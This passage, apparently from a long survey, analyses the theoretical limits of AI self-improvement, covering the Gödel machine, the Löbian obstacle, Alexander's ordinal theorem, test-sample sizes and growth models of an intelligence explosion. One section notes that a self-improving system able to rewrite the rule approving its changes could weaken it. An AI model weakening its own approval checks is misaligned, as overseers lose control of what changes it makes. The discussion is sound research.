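Zenil and colleagues describe the true bits as independent verification, but these bits also gave the program part of the answer, whereas a test only shows whether an answer is right. Picking one rule out of 11,250 takes about 13.5 bits of information, more than 8 bits can supply. The program that accepted its own predictions therefore lacked the information to succeed, just as T does with the unreliable report of the coin. The experiment demonstrates the value of new information more clearly than the value of verification.

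The paper also rejects the stronger claims that searching for short programs gets around the data-processing inequality and that outside data must always make up at least a fixed share of what a system learns from. Suppose each new version's beliefs are a weighted average of the truth and the previous version's beliefs. If the truth gets a weight of 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, its weight falls towards zero, but after 99 rounds only 1% of the original error remains. If the weights are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half the error always remains. In this model, the error shrinks towards zero only if the sum of the weights grows without limit. The model assumes that the outside data are accurate and that the truth stays the same, which isn't so when the question is how to build the next AI system.

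According to the paper's subtitle, self-improvement and the singularity "are not near" without symbolic model synthesis. This means building explicit models, such as programs or equations, deriving predictions from them and testing those predictions against something the system doesn't control. A neural network that does this would meet the condition, so the argument concerns systems that learn only from their own output. It leaves open whether T, with a laboratory and the ability to write and run code, could build a better successor.

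### Levels of computability

Another limit is on which problems a system can solve at all, however long it takes. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, starts with a resource A, which stands for all the answers a system can look up, for example in a database. A yes-or-no problem belongs to A's level if some program that can consult A always reaches the right answer eventually.

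Lu proves that self-revision never takes a system out of its level. Suppose T rewrites its problem-solver, its tests and even the part of itself that does the rewriting, any number of times, and always ends up with the right answer. One fixed program could simulate this whole process, including every revision. That program solves the problem with the help of A, so the problem was already in A's level. So no amount of self-revision will let T solve the halting problem for programs that consult A.

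This hardly matters for real systems, because the levels ignore time and memory. Lu writes that staying on one level "places no quantitative upper bound on practical improvement". For example, an agent might answer questions by a slow general method and store each answer in a table. The table, and the range of questions the agent can answer instantly, could grow forever without changing the agent's level. AlphaZero is also on the same level before and after training.

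A rich environment wouldn't usually change the level either. Any finite amount of data could have been part of the program from the start, so even a billion books would leave T at the same level. Outside answers can raise the level only if they form an endless supply that no program with access to A could have calculated. Ordinary digital computers given only computable inputs are all on the lowest level, whether they run a calculator or a future superintelligence, so T's level can't be used to predict whether it will build a better successor.

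### Which environments help

New information helps most when T can choose what to ask. In Lu's example, a teacher answers yes or no according to a hidden rule about the last three binary digits of a number. A learner that already knows how rules of this type work asks about 3, 5 and 6. The answer for 6 follows from the answers for 3 and 5, so the third question adds no information and two possible rules remain. If the learner asks about 1 instead of 6, it can work out the whole rule and no longer needs the teacher.

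In Lu's experiments, learners sometimes did much worse when they could not choose their examples. When 99% of the examples came from a narrow range, a learner that took examples as they arrived could be sure of the rule in under 5% of trials, because it rarely saw the ones it needed. A learner that picked its own questions from a suitable list succeeded every time. Somebody had to supply that list, and Lu proves that no general method can produce such lists for arbitrary programs. Still, Zenil's program also learned faster when it asked about what it was least certain of. T would therefore learn more from an environment where it can run its own experiments than from the same amount of data that arrives by chance, and it would learn nothing from extra copies of a book it has already read.

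An environment can provide quick tests but little information, as chess does. Tests of a program's speed are similar, since T can time the old and new versions. Each pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit, so T needs many results, and the time each test takes matters a great deal. A one-second test can run 86,400 times a day, but a three-month test can run only four times a year, so a more intelligent T would have to make much better use of each result. Medicine is the opposite of chess, because patients provide plenty of new information but a trial can take years. A separate problem is whether T can trust a test once T is more intelligent than the people who wrote it.

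A fixed task, such as the chess games in Mahoney's example, also stops being useful once T has mastered it. Yampolskiy notes that a computer has already solved checkers completely. On a smaller scale, the best version of Zenil's program could learn nothing from further rounds after it had found all 48 rules. Self-play delays this point because the opponent improves whenever the learner does, but the game stays the same.

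Mathematics doesn't run out in this way. Since no program can solve the halting problem, there will always be questions that T and its successors can't answer. Some families of problems also have answers that are easy to check at every level of difficulty. For example, T could multiply two large prime numbers and ask a successor to recover them from the product. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, and T can make the problem harder by using longer primes. The difficulty has to rise gradually, though, because a successor learns little if it fails every problem or solves them all.

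Getting better at factoring numbers wouldn't necessarily make T better at designing AI systems. To improve at that, T needs an environment that includes AI research. The research gets harder as T improves, because each success leaves a more capable system to improve on, and every experiment can provide new information. But AI research lacks the kind of tests AlphaZero had, which were quick and took little compute.

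## Whether a system can recognise a successor better than itself

Since AI research has no equivalent of a chess result, T needs another way to tell a better successor from a worse one. Mahoney objected that an agent able to test for greater intelligence than its own would already have that intelligence.

A system can recognise a successor better than itself at many problems, because a solution is often much easier to check than to find. Suppose a system has a list of 60 large numbers and must find some that add up to a given total. There are over a billion billion possible selections, so trying a billion per second could take 36 years. Checking a proposed selection takes at most 59 additions. A system that can do little more than add can therefore recognise a successor that is far better than itself at this problem. Similarly, a beginner who knows the rules of chess can find out which of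 two programs is better by having them play 1,000 games and counting the wins, even if either program would beat the beginner every time.

To call a successor "more intelligent" is to make a claim about a vast number of tasks, most of which nobody has set yet, so a correct answer to one task doesn't establish it. Some answers are also hard to check. If the successor proposes a five-year research plan, the original system may have to understand the subject as well as the successor does to tell a good plan from a merely persuasive one. The successor also has to be good at designing successors. To check that directly, the original system would have to wait for the successor to design the next machine and then judge whether that machine was better than the successor, which is the same problem.

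T could instead try to prove in advance that a change is an improvement, or test the new version on a sample of tasks and infer how it will do on the rest.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that rewrites itself only when it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. It works as follows:

1. The programmers write axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, what they know about the environment, and a utility function. The utility is typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
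2. One part of the program, the problem solver, acts in the environment. It can be any ordinary learning algorithm.
3. Another part, the proof searcher, generates possible rewrites and tries to prove things about them. It can only add axioms and apply rules of logic, so it can't insert an invalid step.
4. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to a rewrite at a stated time has higher utility than leaving the program alone and continuing the search.
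5. If it finds one before the stated time, the machine runs the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The machine can also use its observations as premises. If it has run a subroutine and seen the output, it doesn't have to derive that output from the axioms.

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite adopted in this way is "globally optimal", in the sense that switching now has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find something else. Suppose that the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 point per step. One rewrite would earn 2 points per step but delete the proof searcher, for a total of 2,000. If the machine waits, it will find a rewrite after 100 steps that earns 5 points per step, for a total of 4,600. The first rewrite doubles the machine's earnings, but the machine shouldn't adopt it, because it would have to prove that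 switching now has higher utility than waiting, which is false.

Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't contradict one another. But consistent axioms can still be false, so the guarantee also depends on how accurately the programmers described the world. If they wrongly include an axiom that a certain lever always produces a reward, the machine could correctly deduce that it should rewrite itself to do nothing but press the lever.

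The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and "this rewrite is useful" may be one of them. Schmidhuber acknowledges that for some environments and utility functions, no rewrite can be proved useful. Even when a proof exists, it may be too long to find in the time available.

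His initial searcher runs every possible proof-finding program in turn and gives shorter programs more time. Its running time is at most a constant multiple of what the best program would need, but the constant can be enormous. If the programming language has 10 instructions, a given 20-instruction program gets roughly 1/10^20 of the time. Even if that program could find the proof in one second, the full search might take about 3 trillion years. The machine could rewrite the searcher to make it faster, but it would first have to find the proof for that rewrite using the slow version.

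Some proofs are easy. If a change would double the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to make, the machine may be able to prove the change worthwhile without calculating the exact utility of either version. Schmidhuber also argues that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "then humans cannot do much either". This overlooks trial and error, which engineers already use to improve neural networks without such proof.

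### Trust in a successor that uses the same logic

Proving that a successor is better becomes harder when the successor also acts on proofs. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares study a simpler relative of the Gödel machine, with a safe default action and a clever component that may suggest a different one. The machine follows a suggestion only if the component supplies a valid proof that it is at least as good as the default. Anyone who trusts the logic can conclude that the machine's expected result is never worse than the default's.

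Suppose that T works this way and wants to build a successor that does too. T can't foresee every proof the successor will find, so it needs a general assurance that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same logic F, T has to show in F that F's own proofs can be trusted. Löb's theorem makes this impossible for any useful logic. For any statement P:

If F proves "if F proves P, then P is true", then F proves P.

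So F can vouch for its own proofs of P only if it already proves P. If it vouched for its proofs of every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and would be worthless. The argument for the theorem is short:

1. Logicians can construct a sentence L that amounts to "if F proves L, then P is true".
2. Suppose that F proves L. Then F also proves that it proves L, and by combining these two results it proves P. F can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if F proves L, then F proves P".
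3. By assumption, F also proves "if F proves P, then P is true". Together these give "if F proves L, then P is true", which is L. So F has now proved L.
4. Since F has proved L, it also proves that it has done so, and P follows.

Fallenstein and Soares call the resulting difficulty the Löbian obstacle, a name from earlier work by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. T may be unable to justify even an obviously harmless rewrite, because the new version would act on proofs in the same logic.

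A system that simply trusts its successor can go badly wrong. Imagine an agent that wants somebody to press a button eventually but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its next version will either press it or have a proof that a later version will, so it can safely wait. The next version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent without that trust can't justify waiting, so it presses the button.

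Two methods get around part of the obstacle. The first starts with a standard logic and adds an axiom that its proofs are trustworthy, which gives level 1. Level 2 adds an axiom that level 1's proofs are trustworthy, and so on. An agent at level 7 can build a successor at level 6, but after seven rewrites no levels are left. A better method uses an endless series of logics in which each treats the next one's proofs as trustworthy, but only for certain statements, such as "the AI never destroys the world", where a computer could check each moment separately. This allows an unlimited number of rewrites.

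The obstacle is therefore a serious problem for a system that requires a general proof before every change, but it doesn't rule out T building a better successor. T can still check each proof its successor produces and accept the result, since it only lacks a guarantee about proofs it hasn't seen. Mathematicians similarly can't prove from their usual axioms that those axioms are consistent, but they use them anyway.

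### Machines that prove more than their makers

A machine can even build a successor with a stronger logic than its own. Suppose that a program proves theorems from a set of true axioms about arithmetic. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that it can't prove these axioms consistent, although they are. The program can print a copy of itself with one extra axiom stating that the original axioms are consistent. The copy proves everything the original does and at least one more theorem. It can then build its own successor in the same way, and this can continue indefinitely.

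The logician John Myhill is usually credited with the idea that a machine can have an endless line of descendants that prove more and more theorems. The idea goes back to his 1964 paper *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction*. Wenyi Wang lists that paper among studies of self-improvement that are philosophical or lack clear mathematical results, but such a line of descendants requires only Gödel's theorem and a program that can copy itself.

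If we measure intelligence by the set of theorems a system can prove, every machine in the series is more intelligent than its parent. This refutes the idea that no machine can surpass its maker. But each machine makes the same small change to its axioms as the last, so none becomes a better designer. The parent also can't prove that its child is trustworthy, because a proof that the child's axioms are consistent would show that the parent's are too, and the parent can't prove that.

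### Alexander's theorem

Samuel Alexander, in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He ranks agents by ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the counting numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on.

Computer programs can serve as names for ordinals. A program that prints nothing names 0. A program that prints only the program for 0 names 1, and one that prints only the program for 1 names 2. A program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, forever, names ω. In general, a program that prints only names of ordinals names the smallest ordinal greater than all of those ordinals.

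An agent's score is the smallest ordinal above every ordinal it knows a name for. An agent that knew names for all the counting numbers but nothing higher would score ω. Alexander argues that naming larger and larger ordinals takes creativity and skill at spotting patterns, because each method eventually reaches a limit and the agent has to invent a new method to go further.

He proves that if X knows the code of Y and knows that Y is truthful, then X scores higher than Y. In the proof, X writes a program that prints every ordinal name Y would ever produce. X only has to reason about this program, not run it. Since Y is truthful, everything the program prints is a genuine name, so the program is a name too. The ordinal it names is Y's score. X therefore knows a name for Y's score, so X's own score must be higher.

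Alexander takes this as evidence against an intelligence explosion. A designer presumably knows its successor's code and wants the successor to have true beliefs, so the successor should score lower. An endless series of such successors is also impossible, because ordinals can't decrease forever. The first step down from ω, for example, must reach a finite number, perhaps a million, and then at most a million steps remain.

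The proof is sound, but its conditions are very hard to meet. X has to know that Y is truthful, not just want it to be. The theorem-provers in the previous section don't meet this condition, because each one knows its successor's code but can't prove that the successor's axioms are true. The makers of today's language models don't meet it either, because their models often state falsehoods.

Requiring a system to know that its successor is truthful rules out even an exact copy. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, considers the objection that a program could print a copy of itself, which couldn't score lower than the original. He replies that an idealised truthful agent can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness, so it can't know that the copy is truthful. The same requirement will also exclude many improved successors.

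Alexander's agents also know every logical consequence of what they know, and they have forever to work it out. They have no environment to learn from. He acknowledges that a real successor would make observations, and suggests telling the parent what the successor has observed before comparing them. But the parent would then know more than it did when it built the successor, and the parent as it was at that time might still score lower. In the 2020 paper, he also accepts that a successor could be faster and better at solving problems, even with a lower score.

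The theorem is closer to a rigorous version of Mahoney's objection than to a limit on what T can build. It shows that, on this measure, an ideal reasoner can't completely understand and vouch for something above its own level, though T may still be able to build it.

Alexander himself describes an exception for agents that collaborate. Suppose two agents each write half of a successor's code and keep their half secret from the other. Neither knows the whole code, so the theorem doesn't apply to either, and the successor could outrank both. If they trust each other, they can both trust what they have built. But if one earlier agent created both of them and could work out the successor's code and truthfulness, the successor must still rank below that agent. The exception removes the proof of impossibility, but it gives no reason to expect that writing code in secret would make a successor more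 intelligent.

### How many tests a comparison needs

Most systems that improve themselves rely on tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent named partly after Schmidhuber's design, decides which changes to keep using benchmark results instead of proofs. A test set is only a sample, so the success rate on it only estimates the rate on all tasks of that kind.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a number of independent tests that is always enough for a chosen accuracy. For a 95% chance that the measured success rate is within ε of the true rate, it requires:

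n ≥ ln(2 / 0.05) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most one percentage point, ε is 0.01 and n is about 18,400. The table also shows how long the tests would take if each lasted an hour and T ran them one after another.

| Largest error | Tests needed | Time at one hour per test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 185 | 8 days |
| 5 points | 738 | 1 month |
| 2 points | about 4,600 | 6 months |
| 1 point | about 18,400 | 2.1 years |
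| 0.5 points | about 73,800 | 8.4 years |

Comparing two systems takes more tests. If T's true success rate is 70% and its successor's is 71%, an error of one point in each estimate could reverse their order. To measure both rates to within half a point, with 95% confidence that both estimates are that accurate, T needs about 87,600 tests of each system by the inequality. This figure is conservative, and T could use fewer tests by giving both systems the same tasks. But small improvements are still hard to detect. By the same inequality, a single run through 228 independent tasks, the size of METR's January 2026 set, measures a success rate only to within about nine points.

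Testing many candidates also makes it more likely that one will score well by luck. Suppose that T's true success rate is 70% and it tries 1,000 changes that make no difference. On a test with 1,000 questions, the luckiest new version will typically score almost 75%. If T fixes the list of candidates in advance, about 53,000 questions are enough to measure the success rates of all 1,000 versions to within one percentage point. This calculation no longer holds if T keeps adding new kinds of candidates after seeing the results.

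### When more data can't keep up

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when a system that changes its own way of learning can still learn reliably. They call a family of models learnable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough to reach both, whatever the source of the data.

Learnability depends on the family's capacity, measured by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of examples for which the family can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. For example, rules that answer yes to every number above some threshold have a capacity of 1, because they can give either answer for a single number but can't answer yes to 3 and no to 5. Rules based on polynomials of degree 9 have a capacity of 10. They can match any ten answers perfectly, even if the answers are random, so a perfect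 match on ten examples is no evidence that the rule will get the eleventh right.

Wang and colleagues prove that learnability survives self-modification if and only if all the models the system could reach, taken together, have a fixed limit on their capacity. Limiting each version separately isn't enough. A family that contains only one rule has a capacity of zero, but a system that can switch between all such families can reach every possible rule. A learner that keeps raising the degree of its polynomials has the same problem, because the capacity of the whole series is unlimited even though each version's is finite.

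The result matters less for T than it may seem to. A computer with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so its capacity is finite. For programs of up to a million bits, the capacity is at most about a million. No real machine will therefore break the condition. But the data needed for a guarantee grow with capacity, and T's capacity could easily grow faster than its supply of data. Even without the guarantee, the successor would not necessarily be worse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often do far better than such worst-case results predict.

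One proposed rule for accepting a successor sets two conditions. The first is a large enough improvement on validation data, which the system hasn't used for training. The second is that the new models stay within a family with limited capacity, and the system's designers must choose that family before anyone looks at the validation data.

Suppose T measures error rates to within one percentage point and must accept only changes that reduce the true error by at least one point. The first gate then requires a measured reduction of at least three points, for example from 20% to 17%. In that case the old version's true error is at least 19% and the new version's is at most 18%, so the true error has fallen by at least one point. T can use the same validation data for every measurement, however many changes it tries, because the error margin holds for the whole family at once.

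The rule also limits the number of improvements. If the best model in the family has an error of 5% and T starts at 20%, T can make at most 15 changes of this size. To go further, somebody would have to choose a larger family and probably collect more data.

These guarantees assume that all the examples come independently from one unchanging source. AI research doesn't provide that, because every new system changes which experiments are worth running. The two gates protect T only while they stay in place. If T can rewrite the rule that approves its changes, it may replace it with a weaker one. Wang and colleagues suggest making the rule unchangeable, enforcing it from outside or requiring every change to it to pass a similar test, but they don't claim to have solved the problem.

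### Ideal scores and small errors

A verifier for self-improvement should measure how good a program is at producing better programs, which may differ from how well it does other tasks. Wenyi Wang's model, described earlier, measures this by scoring each program on the average number of steps the process needs to get from that program to the best one.

Wang shows that consistent scores exist for any finite set of programs from which the process can reach the best one. The definition looks circular, because the scores determine which new programs the process accepts and those choices determine the number of steps, but Wang finds the scores by giving the best program a 0 and working backwards. In his four-program example, p2 produces the best program three-quarters of the time, so it needs 1.33 steps on average. Program p3 does so only a quarter of the time and would need an average of 4 steps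 if it had to get there directly, but it can also go through p2, which reduces the average to 2.67.

A perfect verifier can exist in principle, but Wang's method of constructing it starts from the best program. A system that could use the method would already have the program it was looking for, which is close to Mahoney's complaint. Wang instead suggests judging programs by their scores on design tasks with measurable results. He leaves open how well the process would work if those scores were noisy or biased.

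Even small errors can cause serious trouble over many rewrites. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an agent whose choices are never quite perfect. The agent discounts the future, so a reward one step away counts for γ times as much as the same reward now. At the start, its choices cost it at most ε compared with the best available plan. After k steps of possible self-modification, the expected loss from that point on can be as large as:

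ε / γ^k

The loss can't exceed the most the agent could earn, which is 1 / (1 − γ) if each step is worth at most 1. With γ at 0.9, that maximum is 10, and an initial error of 0.01 can grow to about 0.1 after 22 steps, 1 after 44, and the full 10 after 66. With γ at 0.99, the maximum is 100, and the same error takes more than 900 steps to reach it.

The loss grows because the agent gives little weight to the distant future. A loss of 0.1 that is 22 steps away counts for only about 0.01 today, so a nearly perfect agent may accept a successor that will cause it. The successor may then do badly even by the agent's own standards.

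By contrast, if the agent always makes the best choice according to slightly wrong beliefs or goals, its possible loss doesn't grow with time. For example, if its estimate of each step's value is off by at most 0.01 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, it loses at most 0.2 in total, whether or not it can modify itself. Self-modification doesn't add to the original mistake because the agent never adopts a successor that it expects to be worse.

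The exponential loss is a worst case. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time, with no people to correct it. They don't claim that every such agent would decline. In their model, an agent whose choices are still within ε of the best at a later stage loses at most ε from then on. T would therefore need to check each successor's performance, because carefully approving the first doesn't protect later ones from decline.

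### Self-access and self-certification

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) study whether a system can examine itself well enough to improve. Kleene's recursion theorem implies that a program can obtain its own source code and use it in a calculation, much as von Neumann's machine uses a description of itself. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version.

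A program that can evaluate and modify itself provably exists if somebody supplies computable methods for doing both, but finding those methods is the hard part. The theorem holds whatever the evaluation method prefers, so it doesn't guarantee that the preferred program is more intelligent. A program also can't learn everything about its own run by simulating it step by step, because the simulation is part of that run and can't be completed.

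Zhang and colleagues also suggest that AI systems need to pass an "introspection threshold" before they can keep improving without human help. They call this a conjecture. They think current language models fall below the threshold, but they base this on their assessment of how those models work, not on the theorem. T probably does not need special insight into itself, since it could edit and test a copy of its own weights as it would any other program. It could also design a successor of a completely different kind.

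In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) relative to a set of tasks, how often each comes up, a measure of performance and a budget of time and other resources. He claims that no computable procedure can correctly decide in every case whether a system has AGI, even if the system itself runs the procedure. He concludes that self-improvement is "ill-posed" if it depends on a system certifying its own general intelligence.

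The argument relies on Rice's theorem, that no program can decide every case of a nontrivial question about what programs do. A perfect test for intelligence, for example, would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. For any program Q, one can write a new program that runs Q and then, if Q stops, behaves like a brilliant scientist. The new program is intelligent exactly when Q stops, so testing it for intelligence would determine whether Q stops.

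This is a convincing argument against a test that works for all programs and has no time limit, but T doesn't need such a test. It can reject any successor that it can't assess and choose among the rest. A time limit also defeats the trick with Q, because a tester can run the new program until its time is up and fail it if it hasn't answered. Majumdar's definition includes a resource budget, so the ordinary version of the argument doesn't directly apply to it. Schmidhuber made a similar reply to objections based on Rice's theorem, that only a limited number of events occur in a real machine's lifetime. T can also settle for 95% confidence, which Rice's theorem doesn't rule out.

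Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its general intelligence. This can happen to a system that only just meets the standard. But if 1% of the tasks change, a system's average success rate can change by at most one percentage point, so a successor with a five-point lead over T would still lead by at least three. A slight change to every task is more dangerous, because the successor might fail all the altered versions.

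## When repeated improvements compound

Suppose T can build a better successor and can tell that it is better. On one view, whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on the returns, meaning how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Economists and AI researchers have built growth models to work out how high the returns would have to be.

### A growth equation

Let A be a system's capability, measured on a scale that starts at zero, and let dA/dt be the rate at which it rises. Many models of self-improvement use this equation:

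dA/dt = kA^r

The constant k sets the overall speed, and r sets how the speed changes as the system improves. This k is not Yudkowsky's chain-reaction number. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the doubling before it. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. In the table, A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 per year.

| r | Time for each doubling | A after 2 years | After 3 years | After 3.9 years | After 8 years |
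|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer than the last | 2.25 | 3.06 | 3.90 | 9 |
| 1 | same as the last | 2.72 | 4.48 | 7.03 | 55 |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter than the last | 4 | 16 | 1,600 | no value |

In the bottom row, A passes every finite level before the end of year 4. This is called a finite-time singularity, and the equation produces one whenever r is above 1. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real machine to become infinitely capable. The equation would stop fitting before the singularity, but it could still describe much of the rise.

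Improvement continues even when r is below 1. With r at 0.5, the system in the table is 100 times as capable after 36 years. The equation puts no ceiling on capability for any value of r, so it can't describe a system whose gains shrink as it approaches a fixed limit. Anyone who uses it assumes that any such limit is far away.

### Where r comes from

The usual derivation of r starts with a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

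dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.41 times as fast. The exponent β is higher when ideas get harder to find more quickly, as Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips.

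With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so growth slows down. Jones suggested that technology had nevertheless kept growing exponentially because the population had grown too.

AI could supply the extra researchers much faster. Suppose that an AI system can do research as well as a person, and let A be its efficiency, meaning the amount of research work it does per unit of computing power. If C is the computing power available for research, the amount of AI labour is C × A. Putting this in place of L gives:

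dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and the equation has the same form as before with r = 1 + λ − β. So r is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when research capacity grows faster than research difficulty. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then r is 1.2 and the percentage growth rate rises by about 15% each time efficiency doubles. If the values are swapped, r is 0.8 and the growth rate falls by about 13% with each doubling.

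When A doubles in this model, a company can run twice as many copies of its AI researcher on the same computers, but the copies are no more intelligent. Ord says that such models describe an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", and that an actual intelligence explosion has yet to be modelled. He regards these models as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

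This is a reasonable way to avoid the problem of measuring intelligence, but the model can produce an explosion even if no successor is more intelligent than T. An estimate of r from efficiency data is therefore weak evidence about whether T could build a more intelligent successor, although a billion tireless copies of a good researcher would presumably help.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

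The equation makes exponential growth look like a knife edge. If r is even slightly above 1, there is a singularity. Ord shows that this depends on the decision to raise A to a power, which is convenient but fairly arbitrary. In the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any positive function, the time A takes to rise from its starting level A₀ to infinity is:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

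The formula adds up the time needed for each small gain. Growth has a finite-time singularity only if this total is finite, a requirement Ord calls the blow-up condition. The total is finite when f(A) = A², because each doubling takes half as long as the last, but infinite when f(A) = A, because every doubling takes the same time.

The function f(A) = A log(A) lies between these two. Suppose that A starts at 2 and reaches 4 after a year. It then reaches 16 after two years, 256 after three, 65,536 after four and about 4.3 billion after five. When A is written as a power of 2, the exponent doubles every year, so this growth eventually overtakes every exponential. A has 309 digits after ten years, but it never becomes infinite. Each doubling takes less time than the last, but the times shrink so slowly that their sum has no limit.

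Growth of this kind could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of their number, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation to one with a singularity because he found it hard to see how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world. Ord admits the equation describes a narrow range of cases, and duplicated work or harder ideas could easily make growth too slow to fit it. His stronger argument for growth without a singularity concerns how long each round takes.

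### Generation time

The growth equation assumes that every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next. Real self-improvement happens in steps, because T has to design, train and test a successor before the successor can contribute. The generation time is how long each step takes.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a simple model in 1985 that depends on generation time. Suppose that AI researchers work on making computers faster, and that they run on those computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. The total is:

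2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

The model completes infinitely many doublings by year 4. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, which corresponds to r = 2 in the growth equation. The model is unrealistic near the end, because the tenth doubling would take about a day and a half and the twentieth about two minutes, which is too short to build a chip factory.

By contrast, a system that always takes three months to double would double 16 times in four years, making it 65,536 times as capable as at the start. Its growth is only exponential, so it never becomes infinite. Yet it is far ahead of Solomonoff's machines for almost the whole four years. After three years, it has improved 4,096-fold and they have improved fourfold. They overtake it about half an hour before the end of year 4. Whether growth has a singularity can therefore matter much less than how long the doublings take in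 practice.

Ord proves that growth in steps passes every finite level before a fixed date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one.

Suppose that every generation takes three months, and that the first successor is twice as good as its parent, the second four times as good, the third sixteen times as good, and so on. The growth is far faster than exponential, but there is no singularity, because only 16 generations fit into four years and each adds a finite amount. Now suppose that each successor scores only 10 points more than its parent, but that the generations take two years, one year, half a year and so on. The scores pass every finite level by year 4.

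The generation times also have to shrink quickly enough for a singularity to occur. If they are one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, ten generations take 2.9 years and a thousand take 7.5. The total grows without limit, so there is no singularity even though the generations become arbitrarily short.

If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, as Chalmers supposes, a hundredfold increase in intelligence takes 49 generations. That would be 49 years at one generation a year, or about four years at one a month. His argument doesn't settle how long a generation takes, because the proportionality thesis concerns only how intelligent each successor is.

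Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different model. He defines a reproduction number, like an epidemic's, that compares how strongly an improvement boosts later research with how quickly research gets harder. When the number is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow with each development cycle. More computers or researchers can speed up progress without changing this number. However fast the research goes, the cycle's length limits how fast the effects can grow. If the number is 2 and the cycle takes six months, an extra gain can at most double every six months.

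The generation time probably has a minimum. AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but Ord expects these improvements to run out quickly if the model stays the same. A better way to train models takes months to develop, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. If T's successors each improve by a fixed percentage and the generation time stops falling, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate than when people did the research. Ord thinks this is quite plausible, and expects the growth to level off later as the systems approach some limit.

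If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, ten years of progress would take one year, but the curve of progress over time would keep the same shape.

### Singularities and the choice of scale

A finite-time singularity depends less on the choice of scale than exponential growth does. If A passes every finite level before year 4, so does its logarithm, because logarithms have no upper limit.

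On a scale with a maximum, by contrast, a small improvement can make a related measure infinite. Suppose that a system fails on one task in 100, later on one in 1,000, and by year 4 on none. The average number of tasks between failures has risen from 100 to infinity, which is a singularity, though the success rate has risen only from 99% to 100%. Ord warns that METR's time horizon could go to infinity in much the same way if a system did every kind of task in METR's set perfectly. That system might still be less intelligent than a person at things the tasks don't test.

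### Efficiency and capability together

Models that measure only efficiency assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Tadepalli objects that this implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model divides AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. He holds the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power fixed.

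An explosion then requires both AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but research still has to wait for people to do the rest. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and research needs them all in fixed proportions, as in Thorstad's example, research can become at most ten times as productive. On Tadepalli's baseline assumption, extra work on some tasks can partly make up for too little on others, and the limit is about 370 times.

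If AI improves only in capability, it can do more kinds of task, but the same computing power has to cover all of them. The supply of AI labour doesn't grow, so it can't keep up as ideas get harder to find.

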